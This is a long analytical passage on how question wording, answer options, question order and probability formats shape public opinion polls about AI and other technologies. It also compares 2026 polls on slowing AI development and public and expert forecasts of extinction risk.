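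In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) used an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans to study how people form opinions about nanotechnology. One randomly chosen group read a short, balanced account of the technology's possible risks and benefits, and another group got almost no information. The researchers also measured whether participants favored individualism or collective responsibility, and whether they accepted social hierarchies or wanted more equality.

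Without the balanced text, people with opposite values had similar views of nanotechnology. With it, individualists who were comfortable with hierarchy became more favorable, and egalitarians who favored collective responsibility became less so. The text covered both sides, and people's values affected which points they gave weight to. People who like new technology are probably more likely to read about it, which would make familiarity look like a cause of support in the earlier polls when it isn't.

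This is one experiment with one short text, and people who follow a technology for years may react differently from people who read a few paragraphs about it. But it shows how a survey's headline figure can mislead even when the sample is representative. If half the public becomes more worried as it learns and the other half becomes less worried, the figure may not change.

Values are linked to attitudes toward AI too. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 about AI in general and six uses of it, from medical diagnosis to weapons. Individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and skepticism about technology all helped to explain people's views. The benefits people expected from AI helped to explain their support for using it, but not their support for governing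 it. The researchers measured values and attitudes in the same survey and assumed that the values came first. They also gave no one new information, so the study can't show whether learning about AI divides people, as learning about nanotechnology did. The results do suggest that even before ChatGPT, answers about AI were not just random guesses.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Two 2025 surveys of Americans' views on AI seemed to conflict. Ipsos found that 42% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

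Most of this disagreement arises because Ipsos asked people to judge products, while Pew asked about their feelings. A woman who finds her chatbot useful but worries that AI will take her son's job can give Ipsos a positive answer and Pew a negative one without contradicting herself. The five-to-one ratio also leaves out the about 40% of Pew's respondents who said they were equally concerned and excited or gave no answer.

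The research firm Second Raven put Ipsos's statement to 500 American adults on October 30, 2025, and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing when they answered. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had pictured something futuristic.

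Respondents' opinions depended less on what they pictured than on whose interests they considered. Among the 64% who thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

The data don't support Second Raven's claims that these are "opposing conclusions" and that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. Nobody randomly assigned people to think about themselves or about society, and someone who already dislikes AI may bring up job losses for that reason. The interviewer also asked people what they had been thinking about only after they had answered. The group that considered society had about 180 people, so the skeptics' 8-point lead in that group has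 a margin of error of roughly 12 points. A safer reading is that people who thought about themselves were clearly positive and people who thought about society were divided.

The study also does not explain Ipsos's result. Second Raven found 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing, while Ipsos found 42% and 41% on what Second Raven describes as the same question. If the only difference were that more people in Ipsos's sample were thinking about society, about 65% of them would have to be doing so to bring agreement down to 42%. At Second Raven's rates, that would raise disagreement only to 29%, so the samples, dates or answer options must also have contributed. It is still plausible that people answer differently when they think about society than when they think about their own lives, as Zaller's model would predict. A split-ballot experiment could test this by having half the sample list AI's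 effects on their own lives, and the other half its effects on the country, before they see the statement.

Researchers have tested whether the name used for a technology changes people's opinions of it. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 82 percent of Americans agreed that the technology requires careful management, and it made little difference whether the question said "AI" or "robots". This is perhaps because the statement is so easy to accept that changing a word could have little effect.

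In a separate experiment in the same survey, people chose which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search, Netflix recommendations and driverless cars, but not for social robots. People evidently attach different meanings to these words, whether or not this affects their views on policy.

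The label can also change how people judge a particular system. *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, that varied the term for automated decision-making systems. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Polls about "algorithms" in hiring and "AI" in hiring may therefore produce different results even if they are about the same software.

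Pollsters could avoid some of this confusion by defining AI before asking about it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people first defined AI in their own words. Some described it as computation or something humans design, some as an imitation of human intelligence, and some as a sentient, autonomous being. The researchers then showed each person one of five definitions, all presenting AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterward, 21% said their understanding had changed, and scores on a set of questions about AI improved.

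The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the questions was whether AI is designed to search for patterns in data, which people had just read in the definitions. The pilot also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing a definition. One definition also included the claim that AI has no awareness or consciousness, which would steer respondents if it opened a poll on AI risk. A more neutral definition would at least get everyone to answer about the same thing, but most of the public will never have read it, and their opinions of "AI" will still be partly about sentient machines.

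## How wording and answer options change the result

After defining "AI", a pollster still has to word the rest of the question and decide which answers to offer. In the 1970s the American sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured the effects of these choices in a long series of split-ballot experiments, collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Pollsters have repeated few of those experiments with questions about AI, so the best measurements of some effects are about fifty years old and concern crime or free speech. Comparing AI polls gives a rough estimate of the size of other effects.

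### Agreement with any statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people agree to be polite. Others think first of reasons the statement might be true and answer before they think of any against it. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 60% did. They reversed the statement for a second group, and 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. A third group had to choose between the two, and only 46% blamed individuals.

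If everyone took a side and nobody agreed out of habit, the two agreement rates would add up to 100%, but they add up to 117%. If a fraction x of people agree with anything and the rest answer sincerely, the two rates add up to 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, so x is about 17%, which is enough to turn a minority into a comfortable majority.

In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans surveyed at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable unintended ones. If everyone rated both statements, at least 21% agreed with both. A technology can easily have both kinds of outcome, so this overlap doesn't by itself show acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

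The same survey has two statements that do contradict each other. On whether AI will make life better or worse for the average person, 45.4% agreed with "better" and 34.9% with "worse". These add up to only about 80%, so if acquiescence inflated them, people who agreed with neither more than offset the effect. Quoted alone, the 69.5% could suggest that Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, but on this more direct question they lean the other way.

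### One-sided and balanced arguments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov polled Americans about the proposal, and in April it tested whether its wording had affected the result. It asked one group only whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 58% supported it. Support was 61% in a second group that first read a supportive framing, and 60% in a third that read a supportive framing and a short statement of opposition. Opposition stayed between 19% and 23%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it had tried. If each group had 1,000 people, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 4.3 points, so sampling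 error could easily explain the differences in support.

That month the research organization Rethink Priorities put a similar question, meant to be more neutral, to 2,444 American adults recruited through Prolific. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, while Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and added that others disagreed. It found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Support was 7 points below YouGov's lowest figure and 10 below its highest.

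YouGov's experiment makes it doubtful that Rethink Priorities' more neutral framing explains the gap, as Rethink Priorities suggested it might. YouGov's third version also presented the opposing side, and support was only one point lower than with the supportive framing alone. The Rethink Priorities figure is still 9 points below the result for that version, which is the closest match.

YouGov's experiment changed only the framing between groups from the same panel in the same poll. The comparison gave a different result because the two organizations' polls also differed in their samples, answer options and methods of adjusting the results to match the population.

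The answer options account for perhaps 3 of the 9 points between the two polls' levels of support. In YouGov's third version, 19% of people took neither side, compared with 24% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Among those who took a side, support was 74% in the YouGov poll and 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll. If only 19% of the Rethink Priorities sample had taken neither side and the rest had split in the same proportions as before, support there would have been about 54%, 3 points higher. The other 6 points must come from the sample, the adjustment, chance or the remaining differences in wording, and the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

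Including arguments in a question can change answers more than it did in YouGov's test. Schuman and Presser found that adding "or oppose" to a question changed little, but that adding a reason to oppose sometimes changed a lot. Support for requiring every worker at a unionized company to join the union fell from 32% to 23% when the question mentioned the alternative of leaving the choice to the individual. An argument probably has more effect when people have not already thought of it, and by April 2023 many Americans could presumably guess the arguments for and against pausing AI.

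Program for Public Consultation (2025) provided much more extensive balance by briefing people before asking for their views. The briefing describes some experts' fear that AI programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and then describes the view of other experts. This makes respondents less likely to base their answers on one side's slogan. But the briefed respondents know more than the public they represent, so their answers are better evidence of what Americans would think after hearing both sides than of what Americans think now.

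### Middle and "don't know" options

Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle position typically raises the share who choose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The balance between the two sides usually stays about the same, because the people who move to the middle come from both. A "don't know" option has a similar effect. The two options can attract the same people, since someone with no opinion may see a middle answer such as "about right" as a respectable way to say so.

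Several polls of Americans about the pace of AI suggest that wording and answer options affect the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February, when people could answer "not sure". YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the end of May. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the poll's full results. Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development.

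| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |
| Fox News | 60% | 30% | 6% | 4% |

The share answering "too fast" hardly varies, but the other two answers are more common in the polls where almost everyone chose one of the three. If the 16% in Pew's poll who weren't sure had each picked an answer at random, its result would have been about 68%, 24% and 7%, close to AP-NORC's result seven months later. This is only suggestive, because opinion could have changed in the meantime and the questions were not identical. But the share of Americans who think AI is moving too slowly may not have quadrupled since February, since most of the 8% who gave that answer may be people who would otherwise have said they weren't sure.

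Dropping undecided respondents would make the comparison worse, widening the gap between the two polls from 1 point to 10. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% of Pew's respondents and 65% of AP-NORC's said "too fast". Readers of some polls can't notice this effect because the published results show nobody undecided. For example, CBS News/YouGov (2026) reported one yes-or-no question on AI as 71% to 29%.

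### Question order

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one by bringing a principle to mind. When Schuman and Presser repeated the Cold War experiment on communist reporters in 1980, 55% of people were willing to let communist reporters into the United States if that question came first, and 75% if they were first asked whether communist countries should let in American reporters. Many people who had just claimed this right for American reporters felt they had to grant it to communist reporters too.

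Question order can also affect answers through contrast. In another of their experiments, 61% supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children when this was the first question on abortion. Only 48% did when it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby, probably because not wanting more children seemed a weaker reason by comparison.

Earlier questions can push later answers in either direction, so a reader can't correct for the effect with a rule of thumb. Asking about human extinction first may raise support for safety rules for AI companies, but it may also make chatbots in schools seem like a trivial problem. Pollsters can measure the effect by randomly varying the order, and a careful reader will at least check which questions came before the one in the headline.

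### Loaded descriptions

A single word can change the result even when the policy is the same. In 1974 Schuman and Presser found that 28% of Americans wanted to forbid speeches against democracy, but 44% would not allow them. "Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow". Polls on whether to prohibit some kind of AI may have the same problem.

Descriptions of AI could have larger effects. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts of each. Three months later Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm, and 19% an even balance. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people imagine something hostile. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used a much less alarming description in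 March, introducing AI as technology that lets computers do tasks people typically do, such as creating text and images.

The description is probably not the whole explanation. If it had frightened Monmouth's respondents, they should also have supported regulation more than Rethink Priorities' respondents did, but they supported it less. Both organizations asked, in very similar words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Monmouth found 55% in favor and Rethink Priorities found 70%. Some other difference between the two polls, perhaps in who answered them, therefore accounts for the gap of about 15 points. Rethink Priorities also offered more grades of good and harm as answers, which may have drawn people away from the middle.

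Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes how people see it. Americans on Prolific answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and excerpts, and then answered more questions. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos or products. Each packet had two versions. One said, for example, that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. A further group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After the researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained, of whom 97 had read the articles on risk.

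The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Human-like language did not substantially change the answers. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so this result is positive evidence that the effect is absent or small. The articles on risk did change people's views substantially, which shows that the method could detect a change.

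The result makes it less likely that a phrase like "think for themselves" caused most of the pessimism in Monmouth's poll, but doesn't rule it out. The participants read several pages of explanation, which may dilute the effect of any one phrase, while a person on the phone with a pollster has little else to go on. Hou and colleagues also point out that years of exposure to such language could have effects that a single sitting would miss. The finding about the risk articles may be more useful to poll readers, because it suggests that an introduction describing AI's dangers is more of a problem than one describing AI as if it were a person.

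### Stated costs

A survey question can overstate support for a policy if it leaves out the policy's drawbacks. In a poll by Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, 76% of adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. On another question, 54% preferred more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Support for caution was 22 points lower on the question that mentioned slower progress. But that question was also about government oversight, which some people dislike for other reasons, rather than proof of safety, and it offered an alternative. The mention of slower progress may explain only a small part of the difference.

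Other polls that state a cost found larger majorities. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, which Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted speed even at the price of mistakes. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that about 80% of voters favored a careful approach and 20% rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither result leaves much room for people who were unsure. If one drops the unsure from the Demand Progress result, 70% of the rest chose oversight, so the three polls are closer than they look. (It is also hard to be against getting something right the first time.)

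In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 91% considered it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Support was 86% on the question about independent safety standards, which mentioned slower development. Slower development is not a cost to people who think AI is developing too fast, and it may appeal to them. AP-NORC found that 64% hold that view, which may explain why support was only 5 points lower. Mentioning higher prices or delayed medical treatments would better test how much people want the standards.

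Questions about priorities leave out trade-offs in another way. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Respondents could call both important, so the answers show which goal is more popular but not which one people would choose when the two conflict.

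### The polls of autumn 2026

American polls from September 2026 by Quinnipiac, AP-NORC, CBS and Politico asked about the pace of AI development in different ways. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes the Politico poll, which surveyed more than 2,000 adults.

| Poll | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 23% another option or no answer |
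| Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support; 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| CBS News, published September 18 | Slowing or stopping AI development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
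| Politico, September | Whether AI is now advanced enough to pause development outright | 48% pause |

All of these polls suggest that more Americans want AI development to slow down than want it to continue at its present pace or go faster. Politico's poll offered a starker choice, but Trump voters still favored pausing over continuing to build powerful AI for its potential benefits by 44% to 40%, and Harris voters did so by 58% to 28%. The preference also appears in the earlier polls that included a "not sure" option and in those that stated costs. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a campaigning organization, reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative it offered, including no regulation.

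Polls differ on how many people think AI is moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which half of voters said it was, well below the 64% of adults AP-NORC found. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports 71% from a poll in May. "Most Americans" is a fair summary of these figures, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "two-thirds".

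Support for a complete halt depends much more on the question. Only Politico's poll shows nearly half the public in favor. Quinnipiac found 30%, and CBS found that people preferred slowing to stopping. Quinnipiac's figure is probably lower because its respondents could choose to slow down, and 47% did. If Politico's poll offered nothing between pausing and continuing, about four in ten of that group would have had to choose the pause to raise support from 30% to 48%, which seems plausible.

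The Future of Life Institute found even more support in a 2025 poll, with 64% wanting an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Quinnipiac's option had a similar safety condition but drew only 30%, so the condition can't explain the gap. Part of the support for stopping AI therefore comes from people who want something done about it and would choose a milder option if they had one.

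The 86% figure also comes from a single question about safety standards. A person can support such standards and still think the current pace is about right, so the figure doesn't show support for a slowdown.

### Telling a wording effect from a real difference

When two polls disagree, a reader should first check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. For two separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. A gap larger than that is evidence of a real difference in opinion only when the polls used the same question, answer options and sampling method. Otherwise, the method may explain the gap. Showing that the wording in particular was responsible requires a split ballot.

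Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% differ by less than AP-NORC's margin of error alone, which is 2.9 points, so chance could explain the difference. Quinnipiac's two slower options add up to 77%, 13 points more than the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. If Quinnipiac's margin was about 3.4 points, as in May, the margin on the difference is √(2.9² + 3.4²), or 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A change in opinion is also unlikely, since both organizations polled American adults at around the same time. That leaves the method, and probably the question, because two of Quinnipiac's four options meant less development, compared with one of AP-NORC's three. But Monmouth and Rethink Priorities got results 15 points apart on a nearly identical question, so other differences in method could also be responsible.

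Differences between groups within one poll are easier to interpret. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Both groups answered the same question in the same week. Even with only 600 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the 22-point gap is almost certainly real, although a different question might make it larger or smaller.

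Comparisons over time need the most care. In April 2023, 58% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause, and in September 2026, 30% told Quinnipiac that companies should stop. These results don't show that support fell, because YouGov asked about a temporary pause on some kinds of AI, and its respondents could only support or oppose it, while Quinnipiac's could say companies should slow down instead. To find out whether support for a pause has fallen, YouGov would have to ask its 2023 question again.

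## What happens when the public is asked for probabilities

Most polls on AI risk let people answer with words such as "concerned" or "likely", but a few ask for a probability. Officials already use probabilities to compare risks such as floods and plane crashes, so a number could be more useful than a word. But many respondents make up the number on the spot, and it depends heavily on the format they have to write it in.

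### The same people, two answers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to human survival. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) debated for four months and barely changed each other's minds. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, who summarized some of the results, says they came largely from Britain and the United States.

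The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample the odds of ten other events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The participants then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Human extinction | Extinction caused by AI |
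|---|---|---|
| College graduates, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, as "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Specialists, in percentages | 6% | 3% |

The graduates' estimate for AI fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Their estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. The graduates' percentage estimate for extinction from AI was about five times the superforecasters' estimate, but their odds estimate was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters'.

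The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. This is weak evidence because it compares only two risks, but it suggests that people may have a fairly steady sense of which dangers are bigger, even if they have almost no sense of the right number.

### The format or the examples?

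The follow-up changed two things at once, the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered more.

Tiny risks are awkward to express as percentages. In 2018, 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk estimated, as a percentage, the chance of human extinction within 100 years. Twenty percent of them typed 0 and 12% typed 1, while only 4% gave anything in between. In the "1 in X" format, respondents can make the risk ten times smaller by typing one more zero. People also mostly see odds in this format for rare events, such as winning a lottery.

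*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". This is another reason to expect higher answers in percentages, since people might choose a higher percentage to express the same amount of worry. But the effect seems far too small to explain a factor of 600,000, and the finding is about how people read numbers, not how they produce them. The paper also recommends frequencies for risks below 1% but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. It is easy to mistake a bigger X for a bigger risk, and some of the graduates may have done so.

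The examples could have worked as anchors, pulling people's answers toward the numbers they were shown. Both graduates' medians are close to the odds of a newborn becoming president. But the examples may also have helped people think. A 2% chance of extinction from AI is 6,000 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and some people who gave an answer like that might take it back after seeing the comparison.

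Results can also differ greatly between samples when the format and wording stay the same. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg asked people on Mechanical Turk about extinction within 50 years and gave them 18 answers to choose from, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people saw the same wording, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. One possible explanation is that the answers fell into two clusters, one at practically zero and one at 1% or more. The median would then drop from the upper cluster to the lower one if the lower cluster's share of the sample rose from 49% to 51%.

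A four-way split ballot would separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. Two groups would answer without examples, one in percentages and the other in odds. Two more groups would do the same after seeing the examples in the format they had to use.

### Would experts move as much?

Surveys of AI researchers also ask for percentages, and people often quote the results as a reason to take the risk seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which the median estimate for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. If the researchers' answers changed as much as the graduates' did, that 5% would become about 1 in 12 million.

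The tournament's specialists and superforecasters would probably move less than the graduates did. Most of the specialists already had views on these risks, and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who found that forecasters gained the most from precision when describing very small probabilities, such as 5% versus 2%. This suggests that practiced forecasters don't treat all small numbers as the same, but it doesn't show that they can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Even a much smaller shift than the graduates' would matter. For example, a thousandfold drop would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI into about 1 in 263,000.

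AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who answer 5% really mean something far smaller. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere while all the answers around 5% were confused attempts to express tiny risks. AI Impacts knows of only one case in which the drop has been seen, and says nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who hadn't.

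The point about rounding is persuasive if people start with a number, but many may not. A researcher who thinks "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" could write that as 5% on one form and as 1 in 100,000 on another without misreporting anything. The point about thinking is weaker than it looks, because people who already consider the risk high have more reason to think about it. Researchers who had given the subject little thought also had a median of 5%, the same as the graduates' figure for extinction from all causes. Running the four-way test on researchers would settle the matter.

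Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked about them directly. This makes rare events hard to study, since asking about one changes how likely it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to address the problem by checking whether top forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, scoring forecasters in simulated worlds where the right answer is known, and asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one such as lightning. In September 2025, it still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

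### When 50% means "I don't know"

Another common answer to probability questions is 50%, which many people give without estimating anything. In everyday English, "fifty-fifty" can mean "I have no idea", so surveys that ask for percentages tend to get more answers of exactly 50 than people's beliefs justify. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described this problem in a 1999 paper, *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*.

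Suppose 80% of a sample has a view on some disaster and puts its chance at 3% on average, while the other 20% has no idea and answers 50%. The mean is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 50, or 12.4%, about four times the average among those with a view. The median moves less. If everyone with a view answers below 50%, the sample's median is the 62.5th percentile of their answers instead of the 50th.

People's answers can also drift toward the middle of the scale without reaching 50. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, Navarro (2025) discusses a YouGov survey in which Americans put the share of adults who are transgender at 21%, when the true share is under 1%. Navarro argues that nobody believes the figure is that high. A respondent who thinks the share is about 1% but is unsure might give that estimate 60% of the weight and the middle of the scale, 50%, the other 40%, which comes to 20.6%. A census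 or a good survey can expose this error in estimates of a group's size, but nothing can expose it in estimates of the chance of extinction. A poll result of 15% could therefore come from people who believe 15% or from people who believe something much lower and are unsure of it.

Researchers can explain the scale beforehand. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is equally likely to occur or not. This probably prevents some careless answers, though a person with no idea may still feel that "equally likely" describes their view. A separate "don't know" option addresses the problem more directly.

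### Mean, median and most common answer

Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common was about 1%. The figures differ because people who think the risk is very small nearly all choose the same number, while people who think it is larger spread their answers across 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and so on. A journalist could accurately report either that half of Americans see at least a 15% chance of extinction from AI or that the most popular estimate is 1%.

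High answers from a minority of people can raise the mean well above the median. In the 2018 survey, the most common answer for the probability of extinction within 100 years was 0%, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%. The 13% of people who answered 50% or more contributed at least 6.5 percentage points of that mean, and some of them surely answered 50% to mean "I don't know".

The median is the safest of the three for describing a typical respondent, but it can hide the people who matter most to a risk estimate. If 95 out of 100 people answer 1 in 30 million and five answer 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 30 million, but the mean is about 1 in 200. The graduates' medians fell by a factor of several hundred thousand, but their means could have fallen by much less.

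Rethink Priorities' median was also seven times the 2% that the graduates gave for the same risk and deadline, although both surveys asked for percentages. The samples and dates differed, so we can't tell how much of this gap comes from a difference in opinion.

### Fixed dates and fixed probabilities

A fixed-date question names a year and asks for a probability, such as "How likely is this by 2040?" A fixed-probability question names a probability and asks for a year, such as "By what year is there a 50% chance of this?" If someone had a complete and consistent view of the future, their answers to both would lie on the same curve of probability over time. In practice, even experts answer the two versions differently, which is why AI Impacts randomly assigns each researcher one version and uses it throughout.

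Fixed-probability questions are also difficult because a person who sees only a 20% chance that something will ever happen cannot honestly name a year by which the chance reaches 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025. In the spring of 2026 it asked panelists how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all office work), and then when this would happen if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' medians as 80% and 2050. Very roughly, that means a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), with the chance reaching 50% some time later.

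The college graduates in the tournament survey gave three answers about extinction that are hard to reconcile. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%. Williams reports that their median year of extinction was 2500, yet they expected only 9 billion more births, which would take until about 2092 at the current rate of about 130 million a year. If 2500 is the year by which extinction has an even chance, and the yearly risk is constant, the chance by 2100 should be about 11%, which is at least close to their 5%. Their "1 in X" answer, 1 in 15 million by 2100, fits far worse. At a constant yearly risk, it would mean humanity had an even chance of lasting another 800 million years. Risk need not be constant, and people may simply have pictured a disaster and named a year, but the percentage is more consistent with their other answers than the "1 in X" estimate is.

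Something similar happened when the panel's spring survey asked about AI's abilities. It used a benchmark from the research group METR, which measures how long a software task can be (in human working time) before AI's success rate falls below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the 3.4 hours experts expected and the 3.5 superforecasters expected. The public's forecast implies one doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace AI would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027, but the public's median forecast for that mark was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. A reader who saw only the end-of-year forecasts would conclude that the public and the experts see AI progress the same way.

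Sometimes a figure reported as a probability measures something else. The institute asked its panelists what percentage of them would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid best described AI progress, then reported the answers as the chance of each scenario. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid, would enter 20% for rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal recommended asking for the probability directly. The institute corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

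### The public's record

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but 38 of the tournament's other questions, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and bioweapons, had known outcomes by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Participants had months to work on their forecasts, so effort may explain part of that gap. But individual participants did no better than simply forecasting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

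Participants underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and specialists 8.6%. By contrast, both groups greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had predicted that AI would score 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% a year early. Todd sits on the panel, and his count is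 informal and covers only a handful of questions. These include some that most forecasters got right, such as the lack of any large effect on employment so far. But the misses are too big to depend on the scoring method.

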